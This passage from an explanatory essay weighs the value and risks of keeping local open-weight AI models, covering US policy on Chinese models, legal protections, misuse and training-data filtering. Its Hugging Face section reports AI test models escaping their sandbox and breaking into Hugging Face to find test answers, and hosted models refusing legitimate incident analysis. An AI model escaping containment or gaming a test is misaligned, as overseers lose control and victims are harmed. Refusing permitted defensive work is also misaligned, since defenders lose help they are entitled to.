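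A ban on a model would probably work the same way, so a downloaded copy is much better insurance for a private person than for a firm. A hobbyist's copy would survive almost any rule that a democratic government is likely to pass. A firm's copy is useful only while the firm has the legal right to use it, and the firm could lose that right on a date announced in advance, even with the file still on its server.

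### What happened to the proposals against Chinese models

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the harshest American proposal in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. His bill would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. Wilful violators could have faced up to 20 years in prison. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights might count as importing them. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the new Congress takes over in January 2027.

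The main threat in 2026 was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed foreign organizations with specified goods, software or technology without a licence. By June a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

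The argument intensified in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable (training on its answers) on a huge scale. According to Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were both options. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote that it "seems certain" that the administration would list some Chinese companies. He also relayed an Axios source's claim that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models.

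Much of the industry objected. Signatories of an open letter asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. OpenAI and Google signed within a day. Anthropic didn't sign at first, and critics accused it of wanting a ban. According to *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

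Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, five days after the threats, and by mid-October the administration still hadn't listed any company over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) suggests one reason was that Anthropic had made distillation much harder by limiting what users could extract from its models and banning tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks, an influential adviser on AI, took such measures as a sign that the government had less need to step in.

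Little had changed by early December. The Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List in late November, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) shows that it did so because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. The House committee's report, published on 20 November, compares Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. The headings for its recommendations include "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running", and none mentions a ban.

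Restrictions on government purchases have gone further. Since 30 June the Pentagon has barred Alibaba and Baidu from its contracts, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied having military ties and threatened to sue. But a ban on buying from Alibaba may not cover downloaded copies of its Qwen models, since a contractor can run them without buying anything.

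Two proposals in Congress would restrict the federal government's use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies to use Chinese models or buy software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten named companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. As Zhou explains, it would also cover "derivative models", meaning models made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, quantization, distillation or merging. The lawyer's compressed copy of Qwen would count as one. An American model that had learned from a Chinese model's answers might also count, and its users might have no way of knowing. By mid-October the House had passed its own version of the defence bill and a committee had passed the Senate's, according to *Important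 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December there was still no sign of a final text.

None of this would stop the lawyer from using Qwen for a private client. It could matter if she took on work for a defence contractor that had promised the government not to use Chinese models and required the same of its suppliers.

### What the law allows

Export law is a poor tool for reaching copies in private hands. An Entity List entry restricts what Americans may send to the listed company but, as Stout points out, doesn't stop them from downloading what it gives away. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its old name of Zhipu, and Americans have freely used its models ever since. Hugging Face, for example, did so when it investigated its break-in.

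Stout adds that software anyone can freely obtain also generally falls outside the export regulations. This exclusion covers the lawyer if she emails her Apache-licensed model to a colleague in Canada. It less clearly covers a model whose licence limits who may pass it on, because the regulations count software as published only if people may redistribute it without restriction.

Sanctions are more powerful because they can bar Americans from any dealings with a company. The president normally imposes them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Stout expects this exemption to hinder any attempt to use the law against a free model file. Courts relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

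Congress can get around the exemption by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. That law set large fines for app stores and hosting companies that carried TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it, but no penalty for users. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, mainly because TikTok collects data about Americans. A similar law against Chinese open-weight models would need a different justification, because a model running on the lawyer's laptop sends nothing to China. The government might cite hidden backdoors or a model's hacking ability.

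When the Commerce Department banned sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, it likewise targeted the seller. Customers could legally keep using the software they had, but Kaspersky could no longer update it. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A local model can keep making chronologies without them, so the same kind of order would do it much less harm.

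Owners may also have constitutional protection if weights count as speech. The usual precedents are the encryption cases of the 1990s, but they offer limited support. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a government licence. Three appeal judges ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew their ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor, won a ruling in 2000 that source code counts as speech, but the court sent his case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. In a third case, officials let an engineer export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code, and a court upheld their decision.

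The DVD case is even less encouraging. The appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld the order against the magazine because of what the program did when someone ran it. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are further from human expression than code is, because they function mainly as instructions for machines.

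An essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a good claim to count as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. If they do, the government would need a very strong reason and a narrowly written law to restrict them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional, but argues that safety laws can generally stand. The middle position seems the most likely to prevail, because it resembles how courts have treated other code. On that view, the government could probably forbid companies to distribute a model that had failed a serious safety test, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban on every Chinese model regardless of what each one can do.

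In 2025 Montana passed the first "right to compute" law, and legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed similar ones. Under Montana's law, state and local governments may restrict private ownership or use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The law protects only use for "lawful purposes", and it would not protect an owner from an act of Congress, because federal law overrides state law.

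### What the copy would be worth under a ban

Downloading a model early protects its owner against later rules on supply. If Congress had passed the Hawley bill, someone who had downloaded DeepSeek's weights before it took effect would not have had to import them afterwards. But an early download doesn't protect against rules on use, because a government can forbid people to use something they acquired lawfully. In the earlier example, the lawyer's local model saved her four hours per client file when the hosted one was unavailable. Whether she could lawfully keep that benefit under a ban would depend on whether the ban covered use.

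Suppose first that the government bans hosting. Hugging Face removes Chinese models, and American cloud companies stop running them. The lawyer's copy still saves her all four hours, and it is more valuable than before because other people can no longer easily get one. Her main loss is that she can't easily download its successors, so her copy falls further behind each year. Someone who had saved Kimi K3 and planned to rent a computer to run it would be much worse off. No American cloud company could knowingly rent them one, and they might not be able to send confidential papers to a foreign one. The advice to own both the file and the machine works best under a hosting ban.

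Next, suppose that businesses need a licence to use an open-weight model, and the government grants licences only for models it has reviewed. Hobbyists wouldn't be affected, but the lawyer would, because she is a business even though she works alone. She could still use Qwen to translate a letter from a cousin, but using it for a client's chronology would be an offence until the government approved it. Until then, her copy would be useless for the work she got it for. She would be unwise to use it secretly, because an opponent in court might ask how she had prepared the chronology.

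A licensing rule aimed at Chinese models would leave her hosted service running, so she would lose only her backup, a much smaller loss than losing both. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of such a rule and a 5% chance that the company closes her account. If the two are independent, both happen in the same year only 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 years on average. But they could easily be connected, because a government alarmed about AI might restrict hosted and local models together.

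She can reduce this risk by keeping a second model from another country, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer or one from Mistral. It would take some disk space and an hour or two of testing. If the government allowed only American models, she could switch to Meta's the same day. If it required a licence for every open-weight model, a second model wouldn't help until the government had reviewed it.

Finally, if possessing the model became a crime, the lawyer should delete her copy before the law took effect, since a conviction could end her career. Having downloaded it lawfully wouldn't protect her. The Constitution stops Congress from punishing her for having had the file before the law existed, but not for keeping it afterwards. The federal government did something similar in 2019, when it gave owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, about 90 days to destroy them or hand them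 in. It had estimated that Americans owned as many as 520,000, and nobody knows how many owners complied. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024 because the agency that issued it had exceeded its powers under the statute, not because people have a right to keep what they bought lawfully.

Someone charged with keeping a banned model might have a constitutional defence, though few people would want to risk prosecution to test it. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't punish a man for keeping obscene films in his home, but in 1990 it allowed states to criminalize private possession of child sexual abuse images because of the harm to the children. A court would have to decide whether model weights are speech, and then whether the model was dangerous enough to justify the ban.

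A ban on possession is the least likely of the three bans in the United States, where even the Hawley bill concerned only imports. It is a more realistic worry in the countries where Gladstein's dissidents live. Someone who already risks prison for planning a protest might reasonably keep a forbidden model and use it offline, because it exposes her less than a hosted service that reports to the police. But if the police search her home and find the model, they can add a charge that is easier to prove than planning a protest.

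## Safety training that owners can remove, and the risks to owners and others

Premise 5 is that the risks of keeping a local model are acceptable, both for the owner and for everyone else. A government that bans a model will probably argue that it endangers other people. Safety training makes a model refuse or avoid harmful requests, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove that training. A company that hosts a model can also screen requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy that someone runs at home.

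Z.ai, whose business depends on publishing weights, accepts most of this. The company makes the GLM models and worked with the safety organization Concordia AI on a guide for developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that after a release the developer can't see what people do with the model or trace a crime back to a user. A host can withdraw a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But if Z.ai learned that a published model was more dangerous than its tests had shown, it could only warn people and hope that others, such as software companies and laboratories that make DNA to order, strengthened their own defences.

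The guide adds that the largest open-weight models need so much hardware that only well-resourced groups can easily misuse them. But models that run on laptops are only months behind on many tests, so the price of hardware mostly delays misuse rather than preventing it.

### What attackers have done with open-weight models

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers use programs that security testers wrote to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. The NCSC largely blamed the wide availability of these programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission.

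The NCSC's findings are good official evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but they don't show how many of the attacks would have happened if attackers had only hosted models. The NCSC mentions open models and illegal resellers together and gives no figures for either. It also found that the attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness, that the attacks are easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. But many organizations don't follow good practice, and a forgotten password that human attackers might have missed for years can now turn up in minutes.

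In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, the security engineer Vehent (2026) looks at some of the same attacks and concludes that closing accounts no longer stops attackers who run models on their own machines. He also notes that the attackers used mid-tier models. If he is right, blocking the release of the most powerful open-weight models would not have prevented these attacks.

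Criminals misuse hosted models too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of the accounts it banned. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight ones to avoid monitoring. Nobody can compile a similar count for local models, so the lack of one is weak evidence of how often people misuse them.

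Official evaluations, such as the British and American tests of Kimi K3, measure what a model can do for a skilled user. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which an earlier model, Kimi 2.5, was competitive on structured hacking tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open-weight models could soon match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. No one can limit who downloads a published model the way Anthropic could limit who used Mythos.

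There is much less evidence about biological weapons. MacCarthy recounts how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make a dangerous virus, and the model answered. The anecdote doesn't show that the answer was correct, or that a beginner could have followed it in a laboratory. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Their warning is reasonable, because a disaster expected once in fifty years will usually be missing from a three-year record.

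### One more owner, and a policy of publishing

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that a release adds beyond what people could already do. ComplexDiscovery traces the idea to a 2023 policy brief led by Stanford researchers, who argued that governments should compare an open release with closed models and older tools such as web search.

By this standard the lawyer's copy of Qwen4-35B-A3B is close to harmless, because a thief who stole her laptop would get only a model he could have downloaded himself. She would add to the danger if she let strangers use her computer or gave someone a version without its safety training. Her download is also evidence to Alibaba of demand for such models, but it is one of a great many.

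A policy of publishing open-weight models is much harder to judge, because its effects include everything users do with them. Suppose ten million people each gain $50 from a new model, and criminals use it to commit $100 million of fraud they couldn't have committed otherwise. The release would have a net benefit of $400 million, but the victims could fairly object that other people got the benefits.

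Suppose there is also one chance in 10,000 that someone uses the model to start a pandemic that kills ten million people and wouldn't otherwise have happened. That is 1,000 deaths on average. At $10 million per life, which is somewhat less than American regulators use, the expected cost is $10 billion, or 25 times the benefit. With these figures, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of such a pandemic is below about one in 250,000.

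The figures are invented, and nobody can estimate a probability that precisely. They illustrate why people who agree about fraud and hacking can still disagree completely about whether to publish a model. That decision depends mostly on whether the model gives real help with the rarest and worst crimes, which a developer can at least test for before release.

In 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, its own open-weight model, and adapted it to malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. The company concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models people could already use, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

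Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's baseline changes with every release, because each released model becomes part of what people can already use, and the next developer compares its model with that. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, none of them looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to review the total increase periodically.

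They also recommend releasing a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let selected security companies test the model, then offered it to customers as a hosted service, and published the weights last. This gives defenders a head start, and people who want a backup only have to wait a little longer for a newer one. Staged release doesn't help if the model is still too dangerous when the wait ends.

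### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model that never learned the most dangerous material may be safer to publish. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch, with and without texts on the biology most relevant to weapons.

The researchers listed suspicious terms and used a program to search every training document for them. More than 90% of the documents passed this check. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small AI model read the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the models.

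Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Many of the questions were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. The researchers therefore discarded questions that models could answer by guesswork, and tested the models without showing them the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

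The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. After 10,000 rounds of training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, the models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred rounds, and often within a few dozen.

This is an impressive result, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost around $100 to rent. A government could spend many thousands of times as much, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then. The models were also small and not especially good for their size. The questions tested factual knowledge, but making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, materials and money.

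The filtered models could also use an answer if the prompt included a passage containing it. Other safeguards helped with this, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack. They argue that a model gives limited help in such cases, because someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves.

Research in 2026 has mostly strengthened the case for filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering works better on larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER* by actively suppressing a subject throughout training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To restore the knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text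 as after filtering alone.

Filtering training data can also remove useful knowledge. A model that knows no medicine, for example, can't help a nurse with medical questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that knowledge with both good and bad uses is hard to filter, but still considers filtering safer than the safeguards developers can add later. A company that hosts its model could give the filtered version to the public and the full one to people it has vetted, but a developer that publishes weights has to choose one version for everybody.

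Some developers of specialized biology models already filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, which are trained on genetic and protein data, left out material on many viruses. Until October, nobody had tested how hard it would be to put that knowledge back into such a model.

Filtering probably works much less well against hacking, because most of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming and network administration, which honest users also want the model to know. Tse and colleagues add that researchers have not yet established which training texts give a model which abilities. Filtering, the best available defence, therefore suits biological weapons, where nobody has yet recorded a disaster, better than hacking, which is already happening. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists monitoring after release and resistance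 to tampering among the unsolved problems.

Filtering hardly affects the lawyer, because a model trained without material on viruses can write a chronology as well as one trained with it. If governments required developers to leave this material out, very few people who keep a local model as a backup would lose anything.

### What the owner takes on

The lawyer's own risks are less dramatic, and she can control most of them.

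The easiest mistake is to leave the model open to the internet. Programs such as llama.cpp normally accept requests only from the computer they run on. To use the model from her phone or share it with a colleague, she has to change that setting. If her router also lets outside traffic through and she hasn't set a password, strangers can use the model too. They might only slow it down, but if she has connected it to her client files, they may be able to read those. A criminal looking for a model that nobody monitors could also use hers. This is the main way a careful person could accidentally add to other people's risks. She can avoid it by leaving the setting alone, or by connecting from outside only through an encrypted link with a password.

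No provider monitors how a local model is used, which is part of its appeal. But this also means nobody will notice if a temporary employee uses it on the office computer to write threatening letters, unless the lawyer keeps records and reads them. Tse and colleagues point out that when researchers find a fault in an open-weight model, a fix protects only those who install it. Many different products built on one model can also share the same fault, so they may all fail together. Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning owners can weaken a model's safety training without noticing while adapting it to their own work.

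A model may also have a political slant. Özcan and colleagues note that China's rules on generative AI focus on matters such as content control, and Chinese models often avoid or slant their answers on subjects like Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. This makes no difference in a dispute over a burst pipe, but a chronology that calls a detention camp a training centre could do real harm to a Uyghur client's asylum claim. The lawyer could catch this by giving the same file to an American or European model and comparing the results.

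Deliberately hidden behaviour, such as the backdoors that worry Buterin, is harder to find. Keeping the model offline limits the damage, because a model that can only write text on its owner's screen cannot send the owner's files to anyone. Hosted models can have hidden behaviour too, such as Anthropic's covert safeguard in Fable 5.

The lawyer is responsible to her clients for mistakes in a chronology whichever model she uses. With a local model, she may also be responsible for things a provider would otherwise handle. ComplexDiscovery advises organizations to decide beforehand who will update the model, who will check its output and what records they will keep. It also warns that a developer's misconduct could cause legal trouble for users. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable, a company that builds a product on K3 might face an intellectual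 property claim. Moonshot has denied the accusation. If a stranger commits a crime through the lawyer's unprotected computer, the police may trace it to her office first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Alongside these risks, an owner gets confidentiality and fewer mistaken refusals. The best-known example of both benefits is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in to its systems in July 2026.

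The intruders were AI models that OpenAI had been testing for hacking ability, with their tendency to refuse reduced. According to ComplexDiscovery, they escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. When Hugging Face published its account, it knew only that an automated agent had spent a weekend moving through its systems and had taken several credentials and reached some internal data.

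The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. To analyze them, Hugging Face had to give a model large numbers of real attack commands. The hosted models refused this work, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log weren't sent outside the company for analysis, which matters a great deal while the attacker is still unknown.

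Brookings uses the case to argue that safeguards on closed models can make people less secure, which seems right for this kind of work. But it is one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models. The company writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it sent its complaint to the providers. Providers could reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance, as OpenAI began to do the following month. However, a company in an emergency may not have time to apply, and vetting doesn't keep its data in-house.

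Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model before they need it, but a small company without a server may find this hard to do. In the comments on the article, one reader asked whether Qwen3.6 27B, which runs on a good laptop, would be enough to investigate a similar attack. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, but nobody answered the question about Qwen.

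The break-in also complicates the usual comparison between open and closed models, because closed models did the damage and an open-weight model helped to repair it. But MacCarthy notes that Kimi K3 has escaped from a test environment as well, though it didn't break into anyone's systems. Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make the model behave better or worse, but it does mean the developer can't switch the model off everywhere if it behaves badly.

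### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face published its account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories that day and later more than 200, including Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

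The letter says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace, but it argues against a ban. It says attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and more people can find and fix a model's faults if they can examine it. Relying on a few closed models would also mean that a single failure could hurt everyone.

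Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, and argued that a ban would restrict law-abiding American companies but miss the likely criminals. He wanted mandatory tests of both open and closed models for hacking, biological weapons and misalignment, with an exemption for less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thought the tests would eventually have to be global, and that even China might agree to them because it has as much to fear from a pandemic as anyone.

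The clearest disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's examples come from computer security, where a company can sometimes install a fix on the day it learns of a flaw. Amodei's main counterexample is a pandemic virus, which an attacker might make quickly from easily obtained materials, while a defence takes years. Both could be right about their own subject. But the letter may be too optimistic even about computer security, at least for now. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet reliable.

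The letter doesn't mention mandatory tests. It calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with testing a model before anyone has used it. But it opposes only "premature" restrictions, so a company could sign it and still accept some tests.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks call this kind of testing regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Aircraft and medicines are examples, but large companies dominate both industries, which is the outcome Sacks fears.

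Amodei's exemption for less capable models answers much of this objection, since most small developers would never have to take the tests, but it doesn't help a small company that builds a very capable model. A fair test would also be harder on open-weight developers. Tse and colleagues argue that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its developer is going to publish the weights, because the developer can't add protections afterwards. Under such a rule, a closed model could pass and an equally capable open-weight one could fail. Closed laboratories would benefit, but Z.ai helped to write the rule, so it is hard to dismiss it as their invention.

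Almost everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells the processors that run open ones, and Meta and Mistral publish weights. Financial interest explains the positions of Google and OpenAI less well, because restrictions on open-weight models would have protected much of their business too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but thinks restrictions could favour large companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers. It recommends rules based on what a model can do, whether or not it is open.

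Developers can test what an open-weight model can do without any safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model still can't give serious help in causing a catastrophe, it doesn't matter much that users can remove its safety training. Some people consider it pointless to test open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards that passed the test. Testing without safeguards answers this objection better than MacCarthy's reply that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. That reply is true but not very convincing, since the host of a closed model can notice the abuse and close the account.

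Such a rule would not affect the lawyer for now, because her model is far less capable than the ones that worry Amodei. If laptop models reached the level that the tests are meant to detect, developers might have to stop publishing better ones, and she would have to make do with the last model that passed.

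## Whether private copies limit concentrated power

Both sides of the dispute over open weights accept that publishing them takes some power over AI away from a few companies. Even Tse and colleagues, who want strict tests before release, credit open weights with bringing in new competitors, giving developing regions access and letting more people influence how AI is governed. Many advocates of local models go further, arguing that companies and states will find it harder to abuse their own AI if capable AI runs on very many private computers. A single copy makes almost no difference, so this argument depends on the combined effect of millions.

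### Models, computing power and distribution

A few organizations can dominate AI by having the best models, having the computing power to run many copies, or controlling who else gets access.

Few organizations have the best models, because training one costs so much. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. In July, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) put the full cost of a new version in the billions. Konwinski adds that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs now have essentially no access to the best systems built on that work.

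Computing power is concentrated too. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) called it "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the best models, mostly rent theirs from cloud companies. This slightly limits their independence. Google doesn't have this limit because it both builds models and owns the computers.

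Distribution means deciding who may use a model and for what. In September, for example, OpenAI said it would offer its new Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such limits may be justified, but deciding who gets frontier models is "a new form of power", as Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* put it in June, and nobody has settled who should have it.

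A private copy is most effective at limiting companies' control over distribution, because no company can withdraw it. It reduces the power of whoever has the best models only to the extent that open-weight models come close to them, and it does almost nothing to reduce the concentration of computing power.

### How an open alternative limits companies and governments

An open-weight model limits what the owner of a hosted model can charge. At $150 an hour, the five hours the hosted model saves the lawyer on each client file are worth $750, and the four hours the local model saves are worth $600. If the hosted model were the only one, its owner could charge her almost $750 a file before she went back to working by hand. With an open-weight model available, the owner can charge at most $150 a file more than the open-weight model costs her.

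She pays far less than either amount because AI companies also compete with each other. Open-weight models would matter more to prices if that competition failed. The researchers Korinek and Vipra warn that the AI market could tip, meaning that one company's lead would bring it advantages that widen the lead. An open-weight model would then still limit what that company could charge for chronologies, but not for long autonomous software work, which the open-weight models can't yet do reliably.

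Competition can also improve the terms of access. In September Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Axios reports that the safeguards now interrupt 85% fewer medical or biology questions. Open-weight models may have contributed to these changes, but Anthropic's upcoming public share sale and its competition with OpenAI for the same customers could explain them equally well.

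Having many copies of a model also prevents a single order from taking it away from everyone. The June letter to Anthropic ended all access to Fable 5, but no letter to Alibaba could do the same to Qwen, because people already have their own copies. This protection covers only models whose weights have been published, which are months behind the best.

For dissidents and journalists, the main benefit of a local copy is privacy. In the Journal of Democracy, Gladstein describes what activists have built by instructing AI agents, including online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He argues that nobody can fight "an AI-powered dictator without AI". Models small enough to run on a phone can't yet run such agents, so his examples are better evidence that AI helps activists than that local copies help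 them.

A reporter with a good desktop is better placed. If she received a million leaked pages at about 600 tokens a page, a machine that reads 1,000 tokens per second would read them all in a week, without any outside company learning that she has them.

Chatham House concludes that "only" decentralizing AI access and use can reduce the danger of concentrated power. That seems too strong, because competition law, independent courts and elections, which all predate language models, also restrain powerful organizations.

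### Two theories of spreading AI

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) describes a broader theory of which technologies people should spread. He calls it d/acc, where the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic and defensive, among other things. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without requiring them to trust a central authority. Encryption is a good example because it protects a user's messages without giving her power over anyone else's. Better air filtering similarly protects people against disease without giving them power over others.

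A local model doesn't fit Buterin's theory as neatly as encryption does. It is decentralized, but whether it is defensive depends on its abilities. A model that summarizes witness statements is harmless, but one that finds flaws in hospital software could help the hospital fix them or help a thief exploit them. The theory therefore supports private AI in general, but not the release of every model.

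In the same essay he considers an emergency brake on the AI hardware in large data centres, even though he cares a lot about decentralization. Industrial-scale chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover all such chips or none, so that the people in charge couldn't switch off their rivals' machines and keep their own running. He would want this only if making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak.

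Some oil-rich states neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing citizens' work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who published the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* in 2025, fear that once AI can do most jobs, governments and companies everywhere will have the same reason to neglect ordinary people. Votes and rights may not be enough to prevent this if nobody powerful needs the people who hold them.

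Their remedy is to prevent AI catastrophes, spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions. They want to spread tools that make a person's own work more valuable, such as a model trained on what a plumber knows about the houses in her town. They also want AI to be cheap. An employer could save money by replacing a salaried worker with a system that does a skilled job for $20,000 a year, but most individuals couldn't afford one to work for them. Open-weight models help by pushing prices down.

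Drago and Laine hope that people will eventually have an AI processor at home, but acknowledge that shared servers are cheaper. They also expect AI to outcompete people in the end, so they see personal AI as a way to gain time in which more people could acquire part of the AI economy. It might gain less time than they hope, because cheap open-weight models are as useful to employers as to employees and could speed up the replacement of workers.

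Drago and Laine later founded Workshop Labs to build personal models. Raffel, whose own proposal is very similar, notes that the startup Thinking Machines has since bought the company and that he doesn't know whether the work continues. Thinking Machines publishes model weights, so the idea may survive.

### One household against a data centre

The most serious objection is that an institution can run very many models at once, each better than the one at home. The table compares a day's output from the lawyer's $2,800 desktop with that of a large data centre.

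| Assumption | Her desktop | Large data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One Mac Studio | 100,000 processors, each equal to an Nvidia H100 |
| Model | Qwen4-35B-A3B | A hosted frontier model |
| Output | 100 tokens per second | 1,000 tokens per second from each processor |
| Time in use | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Tokens per day | 8.64 million | 8.64 trillion |

The data centre produces a million times as many tokens as her desktop, which is like running a million models at the speed of hers. The figure of 1,000 tokens per second is a guess that assumes each processor handles many requests at once. If it is ten times too high, the data centre still produces 100,000 times as much as she does. She could also get several times more from her desktop by running requests in parallel, but that would hardly change the comparison.

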